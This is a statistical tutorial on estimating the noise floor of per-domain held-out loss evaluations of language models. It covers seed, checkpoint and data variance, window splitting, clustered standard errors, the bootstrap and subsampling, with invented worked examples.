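# How to estimate the noise floor of per-domain language-model evaluations

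## What a noise floor is and which one a comparison needs

The noise floor of a measurement is the level below which an observer cannot tell a real signal from fluctuations in the instrument and its surroundings. The term comes from signal engineering. People who train language models use it when they change something in training, the score on one kind of text moves a little, and they need to know whether chance alone could have moved it that much. The answer depends on which sources of chance variation they count, which in turn depends on the exact question they are asking.

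### Loss, domains, checkpoints and runs

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the tokens before it. Tokens are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that a program called a tokenizer splits the text into. To evaluate the model, an evaluator takes the probability $p$ it gave to each token that actually came next and averages $-\ln p$ over the text. If the text wasn't used in training, this average is called the held-out loss. It is measured in nats per token, the nat being the unit for natural logarithms, and a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.3 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about one in ten.

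Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of small steps, each on a new batch of text. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A run is one complete training process. A number called the seed determines the run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. The recipe is everything the developer chooses deliberately, such as the architecture, the data mixture and the learning rate. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models with slightly different losses.

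A domain is a set of held-out texts of one kind or origin, scored separately from the rest. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) assembled 546 domains in English and code, using labels the texts already had, such as the Reddit forum a post came from or the programming language of a file. The label does not determine how hard the text is. One of their models had a loss of about 12.9 nats on scientific papers as formatted in one collection, while a model's loss on the overlapping papers in another collection could be as low as 2.6. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of growing a model in stages to 120 billion parameters, reports losses at the 9-billion stage of 1.54 nats on code, 1.68 on science and engineering text, and more than 4 on web text. It attributes some of the differences between Indian scripts to the difficulty of the test sets. The useful comparison is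 therefore between models on the same domain.

In an invented example, a team trains one model under recipe A and another under recipe B, which adds legal text to the training data. The team scores both final checkpoints on code, law and Greek, using 100 evaluation windows per domain, each 1,000 tokens long. On Greek, the loss is 2.310 nats under A and 2.298 under B. The team needs to know whether this difference of 0.012 nats means B is better at Greek or is only noise.

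### Units, and two kinds of spread

Many papers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss in nats per token, so a change of $\Delta$ in the loss multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$. For small $\Delta$ this factor is close to $1+\Delta$, so the change in nats is about equal to the relative change in perplexity. In the invented example, perplexity falls from 10.07 to 9.95, a drop of 1.2%, or about 0.012 nats. Dividing a small published spread in perplexity by the mean perplexity likewise gives the approximate spread in nats.

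Neither unit allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts longer tokens leaves the model fewer but harder predictions. Bits per byte gets round most of this. It divides the total loss on the text by something that no tokenizer can alter, the text's length in bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

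If a token of the Greek text averages four bytes, 2.310 nats per token is 0.833 bits per byte, and the difference of 0.012 nats per token is 0.0043 bits per byte. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) reports that changing the GPU type can shift a score by up to 0.0045 bits per byte, which is about the same size as this difference.

The standard deviation and the standard error both measure spread and are easy to confuse. The standard deviation describes how far individual values lie from their mean. The standard error describes how far the mean is likely to lie from the value that unlimited data would give. For $n$ independent values, it is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the losses of the 100 Greek windows have a standard deviation of 0.30 nats, the standard error of their mean is 0.030 nats. With 400 windows, the standard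 deviation would still be about 0.30 nats because the texts would be as varied as before, but the standard error would halve.

Papers do not always make clear whether the number after a "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states that its error bars are the standard deviation across three training seeds. The corresponding standard errors would be smaller by a factor of 1.7.

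### Where the variation comes from

Four things can change a domain's loss while the recipe stays the same. A different sample of evaluation texts would give a different loss. The same weights on the same text can give a slightly different loss on another machine, because processors round and order their sums differently. The loss also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, because each training step is based on a single batch. Finally, a run with another seed would end with a different loss.

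Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variance on five tasks, including image classification and fine-tuning a small language model. They varied one source at a time over 200 seeds, holding the others fixed. To measure numerical noise alone, they also trained 200 times with every seed fixed. Resampling the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. None of the tasks involved training a language model from scratch, so the list of sources carries over to that setting better than their relative sizes do.

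Benchmarks on which a model writes answers have another source of noise, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In a loss evaluation, the model assigns probabilities to existing text instead of sampling answers.

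A simple way to keep the sources apart is to write the loss on window $w$, at checkpoint $t$ of run $r$, as a sum:

$$L_{w,t,r} = \mu_t + R_r + C_{t,r} + D_w + I_{w,t,r} + e$$

- $\mu_t$ is the loss that the recipe gives on average at that step, over all runs and all text of the domain. Comparisons between recipes are about this term.
- $R_r$ is the amount by which run $r$ as a whole is luckier or unluckier than the average run.
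- $C_{t,r}$ is the wobble of this checkpoint around the run's own course.
- $D_w$ is the difficulty of the window, shared by all models. A page of medieval verse is hard for every one of them.
- $I_{w,t,r}$ is the departure of this particular model from the shared difficulty on this window. Perhaps it happened to learn more about shipping law than its rivals did.
- $e$ is the numerical difference of the evaluation, which mostly shifts all windows scored in one session together.

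Averaging over $n$ independent windows divides the variances of $D$ and $I$ by $n$ but does not change the variances of $R$, $C$ or $e$. We therefore cannot determine how lucky a run was by evaluating it on more held-out text.

Other fields that score many subjects on many items use the same construction. Test theory starts with an overall ability for each person and a difficulty for each question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies it to language models and adds a term for how well a given model suits a given question. Leaving out that interaction can hide a large source of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows this with simulated data in which language models rate the appropriateness of learners' replies. Repeated runs agreed closely, with a median of 0.93 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the largest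 source of error was the interaction between reply and model, at 9.5% of the variance. The models disagreed about which replies were better, and repeated runs of any one model could not reveal that disagreement.

The sum is an approximation. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that their sources of variation are not independent, so the separate variances do not add up to the total. In language models, for example, the wobble may well be larger in an unlucky run, which the sum does not account for. The sum is useful for showing which terms a comparison removes and which it leaves in.

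### Which terms a question needs

When two models are scored on the same windows, both losses contain $D$, so it cancels in the difference. What happens to the other terms depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer. The table uses the invented Greek example, with standard deviations of 0.30 nats for $D$, 0.04 for $I$, 0.003 for $C$ and 0.005 for $R$. Both models are evaluated in one session, so $e$ also cancels.

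| Question | What could have come out differently | Terms that count as noise | Standard deviation of the difference (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this checkpoint better than that one on this text? | Only the arithmetic | $e$ | About 0 |
| Is it better on this kind of text? Both scored on the same windows | The choice of windows | $I$, $e$ | 0.006 |
| Is it better on this kind of text? Each scored on its own windows | The choice of windows | $D$, $I$, $e$ | 0.043 |
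| Would this training recipe win again? One run each, same windows | The windows, the checkpoint and the run | $I$, $C$, $R$, $e$ | 0.010 |

If the question is which checkpoint does better on "this text", the effects of chance in the training run and of the particular windows evaluated are part of the answer. The checkpoint from recipe B has the lower loss on these 100,000 tokens, which settles the question. This kind of question arises when, for example, a company wants a model for a fixed archive of documents. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are public.

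For a claim about "this kind of text", the windows are a sample of all the Greek that the team might have collected. The difference then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.04/\sqrt{100} = 0.006$, and the observed 0.012 is about twice that. If the team had scored each model on different windows, the difficulty term would have stayed in the difference, and the standard error would have been 0.043, much larger than the observed 0.012.

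The recipe question adds the run and the checkpoint:

$$\sqrt{2\left(0.005^2 + 0.003^2 + \frac{0.04^2}{100}\right)} = 0.010$$

The difference of 0.012 is now only 1.2 standard deviations. If the true mean is zero, a normally distributed difference exceeds one standard deviation in either direction about 32% of the time, and two about 5% of the time. The measurement is therefore poor evidence that recipe B is better for Greek, even though it is fair evidence that this checkpoint is better at Greek than the other.

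Most decisions about data and training are recipe decisions, so several papers use the run rather than the token as the unit of replication. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) scores 65,536 tokens in each of three domains but treats the training seed as the unit of replication for its claims about architecture. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) also uses the run as the unit and counts checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of it. This is because, in the additive model, all checkpoints of a run share the same $R_r$, so a hundred checkpoints give no more information about the size of $R_r$ than one does.

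Reruns can also miss part of $I$, because some of it can belong to the recipe and recur in every run. If some of the Greek windows are court notices, the added legal text may help on them whatever the seed, and the team will see a steady gain that would not appear on other Greek text. Wang points out more generally that varying the training seed does not expose data noise, because the questions stay the same. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), which compares small models trained on Greek and English, reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For its validation text, it gives standard deviations across paired seeds. For its test text, it gives bootstrap intervals, computed by randomly redrawing the documents many times, and notes that these exclude seed variation.

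### What researchers have called a noise floor

Authors who use the term "noise floor" differ in what they let vary. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) varies the training seed, or more narrowly the initial weights, since the data order stays fixed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, also mean the spread between seeds, which they compare with the smaller error from sampling 1,000 test items. In *LionVote* (2026), a paper on training image classifiers, the noise floor is the error in the average loss due to the validation set's limited size. Wu and colleagues reserve "evaluation noise floor" for the shift between GPU types, and judge differences within one session by the standard deviation across seeds. Each of these is a different term, or group of terms, in the additive model.

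They also differ in how they turn a spread into a number. Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a single score:

- *Three-Phase Transformer* quotes $\sigma$ itself, 0.046 in perplexity over five seeds.
- Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, take $\sigma$ from three seeds of a baseline and flag results more than $2\sigma$ from its mean.
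- *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, which for independent runs is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$.
- *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, uses $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.8\sigma$, with $\sigma$ from repeated answers by the same models.

Two teams with identical data could therefore publish noise floors that differ almost threefold. The term "seed noise" is also ambiguous. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints before taking the standard deviation across runs, which removes most of $C$ and leaves mainly $R$. Run noise is ordinarily computed from one final checkpoint per run, so it contains both $C$ and $R$.

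In the rest of this report, the noise floor of a comparison is the standard deviation of the difference it would show if nothing of interest had changed. Each comparison has its own noise floor, so the last column of the table above lists four for one domain. The reader must separately choose how many multiples of the floor a difference must reach before acting on it, and that choice depends on how serious a mistake would be.

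### Why each domain needs its own floor

Domains differ in size: the smallest in *Paloma* have fewer than 100,000 tokens in each split, and the largest have a million. If two domains are equally varied, the one with a tenth as much text has a standard error about 3.2 times as large. *Paloma* recommends choosing sample sizes so that the variance is about equal in every domain, which requires more text from more varied domains.

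Document length affects both perplexity and the number of separate documents in a sample. A model predicts text better with more context, which is largely why short posts from the social network Gab had higher perplexity than long forum threads in *Paloma*. A sample of 100,000 tokens could hold 2,000 short posts or two novels. Windows from the same novel share an author, a subject and a cast of names, so a hundred of them provide far less information than a hundred independent windows.

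The variety of text in a domain affects the noise floor through $D$ and $I$. Standardised contracts resemble one another, while a web domain can hold recipes, sports results and poetry, so the difference between two models will vary more from window to window on the web domain than on the contracts.

Chance in training does not affect all domains equally either. In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, the spread in one model's perplexity over three seeds works out to 0.0013 nats on Greek and 0.0067 on English. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), five seeds of a small model that went through its training data 32 times had a standard deviation of 0.02 on web text, 0.06 on books and 0.10 on code. A single floor of 0.05 for that model would hide real changes on web text and make chance differences on code look real.

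## Splitting a domain's held-out text into windows

The noise estimate that takes the least compute needs only one checkpoint and one pass over the held-out text. The evaluator cuts the text into pieces, scores each piece separately and measures how much the scores differ. If one part of a domain gives a loss of 1.9 nats and another gives 2.1, a fresh collection of the same kind of text would probably have given a somewhat different average too, and the spread between the pieces shows roughly how different.

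### The procedure

1. Put the documents in random order, keeping each document whole.
2. Cut the text into $K$ non-overlapping windows with the same number of tokens, at document boundaries where possible.
3. Score each window separately and call its loss $L_w$.
4. Take the mean $\bar L$ of the $K$ scores and their standard deviation, the within-checkpoint spread $s$.
5. Report $s/\sqrt{K}$ as the standard error of the domain's loss.

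$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{w=1}^{K}(L_w-\bar L)^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

The random order matters because collections are often sorted by source or date. In a sorted file of court judgments, one window may hold only tax cases and the next only divorces, which makes $s$ larger than it would be for a random draw of judgments.

An evaluation window can be much longer than a single model input. A window of 100,000 tokens usually consists of many inputs, whose losses the evaluator adds up. Magnusson and colleagues score each document separately, so that no document serves as context for another, and split long documents into non-overlapping inputs.

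Suppose the invented team from the previous section has more legal text than it first used, with 800,000 tokens in 40 judgments of 20,000 tokens each. It shuffles the judgments, puts five in each of eight windows and scores the checkpoint from recipe A. The eight 100,000-token windows give 1.92, 2.05, 1.98, 2.11, 1.89, 2.02, 2.08 and 1.95 nats, with a mean of 2.000. The squared deviations add up to 0.0428, so $s=\sqrt{0.0428/7}=0.078$, and the standard error is $0.078/\sqrt{8}=0.028$ nats.

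### Why tokens and neighbouring windows are not independent

Tokens from one document are not independent. A badly scanned page, for example, raises the loss for hundreds of tokens in a row. Treating every token as a separate measurement, instead of using windows, would therefore make the standard error too small. If the losses of individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats (also invented), 800,000 of them would give a standard error of $3/\sqrt{800{,}000}=0.003$, about an eighth of the figure above.

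Short windows only partly solve the problem. Suppose the team cuts the same legal text into 800 windows of 1,000 tokens, and the spread of their losses is 0.30 nats. The formula then gives $0.30/\sqrt{800}=0.011$, which is still far below 0.028, because it treats the windows as independent. Each judgment supplies twenty windows, and a judgment full of unusual terms is hard to predict throughout, so losses from the same judgment tend to be similar.

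Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. Their correction is the design effect, due to Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states in its discussion of how to analyse repeated measurements. If each document supplies $m$ windows, and any two windows from the same document have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean grows by the factor

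$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

The factor follows from the variance of a sum. For $m$ values that each have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their sum consists of $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, for a total of $m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$. If the values were independent, the total would be $m\sigma^2$.

With 20 windows per judgment and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is multiplied by $1+19\times0.3=6.7$. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this, about 2.6, and rises from 0.011 to 0.027. The 800 windows give about as much precision as 119 independent ones. This agrees with the eight-window estimate of 0.028 because the invented numbers describe the same text and each long window holds whole judgments.

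The correlation can be estimated from the scores themselves. Let $W$ be the average variance of window losses within a document, and let $B$ be $m$ times the variance of the document means. Then

$$\hat\rho=\frac{B-W}{B+(m-1)W}.$$

If the judgments' mean losses have a standard deviation of 0.174, and the window losses within one judgment have a standard deviation of 0.251, then $B=0.60$, $W=0.063$ and $\hat\rho=0.30$.

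Correcting only for correlation between neighbouring tokens is not enough. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with several thousand documents inserted, and compared the result with the original model. They measured how the token-by-token differences between the two models were correlated along each document. The median document had an effective sample size of 74% of its token count, a mild reduction. But this calculation measures correlation around each document's own mean, so it omits any shift shared by all of a document's tokens.

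That omission matters most for long documents. Banaei and colleagues matched each inserted document with a similar one that they left out, and measured how the difference between the two varied from pair to pair. Noise from the limited number of tokens accounted for 45% of this variance for short Wikipedia and StackExchange texts, but only 9% for arXiv papers. The probability that their scores ranked an inserted paper above one left out rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and the rest of each paper added only 0.003. The percentages describe differences between models, so they may not hold for raw losses, but the design effect predicts the same pattern. In the invented legal domain, making the 40 judgments infinitely long would lower the standard error only from 0.027 to 0.026. With 800 windows from 800 unrelated judgments, it would be 0.011.

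### Clustered errors, batch means and the bootstrap

The design effect assumes that every document supplies the same number of windows. Real documents differ in length, and a clustered standard error handles this directly. Write $\ell_d$ for the total loss of document $d$, $n_d$ for its number of tokens and $N$ for the tokens in the whole domain. If $\bar L$ is the total loss divided by $N$, then

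$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_d\left(\ell_d-n_d\bar L\right)^2}.$$

Each term compares a document's total loss with the total it would have had at the domain's average loss. Summing the deviations within a document before squaring captures the dependence between its windows. If a judgment has 20 windows, each 0.1 nats above average, squaring the deviations one by one and adding the results gives $20\times0.1^2=0.2$, while squaring their sum gives $(20\times0.1)^2=4$. When the deviations within a document are unrelated, they mostly cancel in the sum, and the clustered error is close to the ordinary one.

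*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this method to benchmarks whose questions come in groups, and compares the resulting standard errors with ordinary ones for Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44. On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. With $m=10$ in the design effect, that ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. These results are for benchmark scores rather than losses, but they show that an ordinary standard error can badly understate the noise and that a single correction factor will not suit every domain.

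The clustered formula gives too low a value when there are few clusters. It gives 0.026 instead of 0.028 for the eight legal windows when each is treated as one document, because it lacks the $K-1$ in the formula for $s$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$ corrects that part of the error. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have actual rates of 8% to 12%.

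Researchers in simulation statistics have long used the window estimator, which they call the method of batch means, when they average the output of a random process in which each step depends on the last. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Flegal, Haran and Jones, 2008) divides $n$ steps into $a$ consecutive batches of $b$ steps and estimates the long-run variance as $b$ times the variance of the batch means. Dividing by $n=ab$ and taking the square root gives $s/\sqrt{K}$, with $K=a$. The paper then forms an interval using Student's $t$ distribution with $a-1$ degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in $s$. For the eight legal windows, the multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96, so the 95% interval is 2.000 ± 0.065.

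Document length is a better guide to window length than sample size. Flegal and colleagues recommend batches of about $\sqrt{n}$ steps as a convenient choice, but their rule relies on the correlation between steps in a simulation fading quickly compared with the length of the run. For 800,000 tokens, the rule gives windows of 894 tokens, which would cut each judgment into more than twenty pieces. These pieces would be correlated because a judgment has the same author and subject throughout.

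The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. To bootstrap the legal domain, the team would draw 40 judgments at random from its 40, allowing repeats, and recompute the loss over all their tokens. It would repeat this a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the recomputed losses as the standard error. Each time it draws a judgment, it must include all of that judgment's windows. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, resamples whole clusters. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. For an average loss over documents of different lengths, the bootstrap should give nearly the same answer as the clustered formula, so it is mainly useful for checking the code.

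In *GatedV*, Yu and Zhou (2026) used a document bootstrap to compare a standard transformer with a variant that changes one operation in its attention layers. Their held-out sets each had 2,048 documents from distinct groups of websites, and they scored only one 256-token window from each document. They drew 2,000 resamples of the documents, recomputed the average difference in loss each time and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Using one window per document avoids dependence between windows from the same document, but with windows this short, the comparison measures only how well the models predict with little context.

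Some domains, such as a single long transcript, have no separate documents to resample. The block bootstrap instead resamples blocks of consecutive tokens, which preserves the dependence within each block. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), the best block length for estimating a variance grows as the cube root of the sample size, and the results can be sensitive to the choice of length. Overlapping blocks give somewhat smaller errors than non-overlapping ones. The cube-root rule gives only a rate of growth, not the length for a particular transcript, so an evaluator can try several lengths and check whether the standard error stabilizes.

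### Few long windows or many short ones

Long windows reduce dependence but leave fewer values from which to compute $s$. In simulations reported in *Multivariate Output Analysis for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2015), long batches gave less biased estimates of the variance than short batches, but the estimates varied considerably more.

For $K$ independent, normally distributed window scores, $s^2$ has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so for $s$ it is about

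$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}.$$

With eight windows, the estimated standard error has a relative error of 27%. For the legal domain, the 95% interval for the true standard error runs from 0.018 to 0.056, a threefold range. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 51 windows. Occasional extreme windows increase the error further, because a single one can account for most of the sum of squared deviations.

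The following table shows five ways to split the invented legal text. The spread in the eight-window row is calculated from the scores above. The other spreads are what a correlation of 0.3 within judgments would produce on average.

| Windows | Tokens in each | Spread $s$ | $s/\sqrt{K}$ | Relative error of $s$ by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.011 | 3% |
| 160 | 5,000 | 0.199 | 0.016 | 6% |
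| 40 | 20,000 (one judgment) | 0.174 | 0.027 | 11% |
| 8 | 100,000 (five judgments) | 0.078 | 0.028 | 27% |
| 4 | 200,000 (ten judgments) | 0.055 | 0.027 | 41% |

The first two rows estimate the wrong quantity precisely. At 40 windows and fewer, $s/\sqrt{K}$ stops rising, which indicates that the windows are long enough. The best choice here is one judgment per window, because longer windows only make $s$ less certain. Where documents are short, a window can hold many of them, so an evaluator can use a hundred windows or more without cutting through many documents. For simulations, *Batch size selection for variance estimators in MCMC* (2018) likewise found that batch lengths tuned to the observed dependence were significantly more accurate than fixed square-root or cube-root rules.

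Related documents should stay together in one window. For example, several judgments may concern the same dispute, and files from one software project share names and conventions. Shuffling pieces smaller than a document separates related text. If the team dealt the 800 short pieces at random into eight windows of 100,000 tokens, every window would contain a little of almost every judgment. The windows would then look alike, with a spread of about 0.030, and the standard error would fall back to 0.011 despite their length.

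Cutting the text also changes the loss. The first tokens of a model input have little or no context, so the model predicts them badly. Suppose the loss on the first 100 tokens of each input is one nat per token higher on average than it would be with full context. Inputs of 1,000 tokens would then raise the average loss by 0.1 nats, and inputs of 4,000 tokens by 0.025. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint could therefore differ by more than the standard error only because they cut the text differently.

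To reduce this effect, an evaluator can put the preceding text in front of a window as context without scoring it again. *xLSTM* (2024), a paper on a recurrent alternative to the transformer, splits long documents into inputs of 2,048 tokens, fills up the shorter last input with earlier tokens and scores only the new ones. Adding context at every cut takes more computation. The evaluator has to use the same method for every model compared. If the model's input length stays fixed, the evaluator can also regroup the same token losses into longer or shorter windows without running the model again.

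### Domains in which a few documents carry most of the tokens

Small domains often have very unequal documents. Take an invented fiction domain of 100,000 tokens, with two novels of 40,000 tokens each and twenty short pieces of 1,000 tokens. Cut into 100 windows, it looks well sampled. A rough measure of how many documents it really contains is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_d n_d\right)^2}{\sum_d n_d^2},$$

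which equals the number of documents when all are the same length. Here it is 3.1, although there are 22 documents. The measure assumes that the average losses of long and short documents are equally variable.

Suppose one novel has a loss of 2.6 nats, the other 2.2 and the short pieces 2.4 on average. The domain's loss is 2.4. Without the first novel it would be 2.27, and without the second 2.53. The clustered standard error is about 0.11, but it depends almost entirely on how far the two novels deviate from the domain's loss, so it is itself very uncertain. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, recommends being suspicious of any result that depends heavily on very few clusters. One of its datasets had 765 clusters, but the effective number was 10 to 12 times smaller.

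Standard corrections can fail in such cases. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, show that clustered standard errors give valid normal intervals only if the largest cluster's contribution becomes negligible as the sample grows. When cluster sizes are unequal enough, the usual cluster bootstraps fail too. In one example, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 25%. Their tests for this problem rejected the normal approximation in 24 of 31 published economics articles.

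One remedy is to take the same number of tokens from every document, as Yu and Zhou did. The two novels would then weigh no more than any other text. This changes the domain's loss from an average over tokens to an average over documents, and the evaluator has to say so. Chiang and colleagues propose reweighting by cluster size, which has the same drawback, and a subsampling method that keeps the original average. Neither method can add variety to a sample with only three effective documents. The team would do better to collect more novels, or to report the loss for these two books without a claim about fiction in general.

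Even a balanced domain can be too small for intervals based on the normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against these intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and reports that clustered versions also failed in simulations. The simulated items were answers marked right or wrong. Losses averaged over long windows usually suit the normal approximation better, so the threshold may differ, but a dozen documents is still a small sample.

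### What the window estimate leaves out

The window estimate measures how much the score would change if the evaluator had drawn different text in the same way. In the additive model from the previous section, $s^2$ estimates the variance of $D+I$, where $D$ is the difficulty that all models share and $I$ is this model's departure from it. Shared difficulty is usually the larger part. *xLSTM* reports separate perplexities for four files of posts from the message board 4chan, which were 9.58, 9.95, 9.42 and 9.78 for a Llama-style transformer. Treated as four equal windows, these give a standard deviation of 0.024 nats and a standard error of 0.012. The files' order of difficulty was the same for all five models in the comparison, including recurrent ones. Shared difficulty cancels when two models are scored on the same windows, so the standard error of one checkpoint is usually too large to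 serve as the noise floor for comparing them.

The estimate does not include noise from training. In the statistical model, the random effects of the run, $R$, and the checkpoint, $C$, shift all windows' scores by the same amount, so they cancel when the evaluator subtracts the mean. Two runs can therefore have the same $s$ even if one scored better by chance.

Splitting held-out text into windows does not measure variation between training seeds, which can be large. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which trains models to represent sentences in ancient languages, measured variation across both seeds and test sentences on a Latin text. The standard deviation of its scores across three training seeds ranged from 0.013 to 0.029, depending on the metric. This was of the same order as the half-widths of its bootstrap intervals over test sentences, which are about two standard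 errors.

With Yu and Zhou's smaller model, the new variant lowered held-out loss by an average of 0.0206 nats over five pairs of runs, with a document-bootstrap interval of 0.0194 to 0.0219. But the perplexity improvement in individual pairs ranged from 0.33% to 3.74%, or about 0.003 to 0.038 nats. The bootstrap held the trained models fixed, so its narrow interval does not predict the gain from a sixth pair of runs.

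## Re-evaluating the same checkpoint on more text and on other machines

The window estimate uses one sample of text to estimate how much the score would differ on another. An evaluator with enough text can check this by scoring the same checkpoint on many samples of several sizes and measuring how quickly the variation in scores shrinks as the samples get larger. Scoring the checkpoint again on the same text with another machine measures the numerical term $e$ of the additive model.

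### The sample-size curve

1. Score every document in the domain once, separately, and save its total loss and its number of tokens.
2. Choose several sample sizes $n$, such as 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens.
3. At each size, draw 20 random subsamples of whole documents and compute their losses from the saved totals.
4. Plot the standard deviation of the 20 losses against $n$, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

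The model runs only once because every subsample reuses the saved totals. If the documents are independent, the variance of the loss is $b/n$, where $b$ depends on how varied the domain is and how long its documents are. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{b}\,n^{-1/2}$, which plots as a straight line with slope −1/2 on logarithmic axes.

In the invented legal domain, the mean losses of 20,000-token judgments had a standard deviation of 0.174 nats, so $b$ is $0.174^2\times20{,}000$, or about 600. With 20 subsamples, each plotted standard deviation has a relative error of about 16%. A slope estimated from two subsample sizes a factor of ten apart therefore has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish −1/2 from zero but not from −0.4.

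### Subsampling a finite pool

Subsamples usually come from a fixed pool of $N$ tokens, so their scores vary less than scores on fresh text would. Two random halves of the pool share half their documents on average, so their scores tend to agree. When the subsample size $n$ equals $N$, every subsample is the whole pool and the spread is zero, although a fresh pool would still give a different loss.

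Drawing without replacement multiplies the spread by

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{n}{N}}.$$

This is the design effect from the previous section with a negative correlation. The deviations of all $M$ documents from the pool's mean add up to zero, so after one hard document, the remaining ones are slightly easier on average. For documents of equal length, the correlation between two draws is $-1/(M-1)$. This multiplies the variance for a subsample of $m$ documents by $1-(m-1)/(M-1)$, which is close to $1-m/M$.

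The following table applies this to the 40 invented judgments.

| Subsample | Share of the pool | Spread between fresh samples | Spread between subsamples of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 1/8 | 0.078 | 0.073 |
| 200,000 tokens | 1/4 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 400,000 tokens | 1/2 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| 600,000 tokens | 3/4 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 800,000 tokens | all | 0.027 | 0 |

At half the pool, the spread across subsamples is about 30% too small. The curve is also too steep, with a slope of −0.79 between a quarter and a half of the pool. Dividing each spread by the factor above corrects both errors. Without the correction, the spread of half-size subsamples equals the standard error of the whole pool, here 0.027, because halving the sample size doubles the variance and drawing from a finite pool halves it.

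Disjoint subsamples need no correction. A hard document that lands in one of them is missing from all the others, which widens the differences between their scores by exactly as much as the fixed pool narrows them. The eight long windows of the previous section were disjoint subsamples. However, a pool yields few of them. It contains only two disjoint halves, for example, and two values give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. A thousand overlapping halves give a smoother estimate, but they still use the same 40 judgments.

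### What the fitted intercept can mean

To look for variation that more text would not remove, an evaluator can fit

$$\text{variance}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}.$$

A negative $a$ usually comes from leaving out the finite-pool correction. Multiplying $b/n$ by $1-n/N$ gives $b/n-b/N$, so the fit will return $a=-b/N$.

A positive $a$ means that the subsamples differ in some way that does not average out as they get larger. This happens when larger samples contain longer extracts from the same number of documents. The limit of 0.026 nats for 40 very long judgments in the previous section corresponds to $a\approx0.0007$. It can also happen when each subsample comes from a different year or website, or when the subsamples are scored on different machines. Chance can also produce a positive $a$. A variance estimated from 20 subsamples has a relative error of 32%, so the fit cannot detect an $a$ that is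 small compared with $b/n$ at the largest size.

Like the window estimate, the intercept leaves out noise from training, so an intercept of zero is compatible with any amount of run noise.

### How Paloma chose its sample sizes

In 2023, Magnusson and colleagues measured how perplexity varied with sample size to decide how much text their benchmark needed. They took checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, an open model with weights saved throughout training, and scored them on C4, a filtered crawl of the web. At each sample size, they drew 20 uniform subsamples and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the perplexity. The standard deviation fell steadily as the samples grew, and also fell as the model trained on more data. The mean stayed fairly level, apart from a slight downward trend at the smallest sizes.

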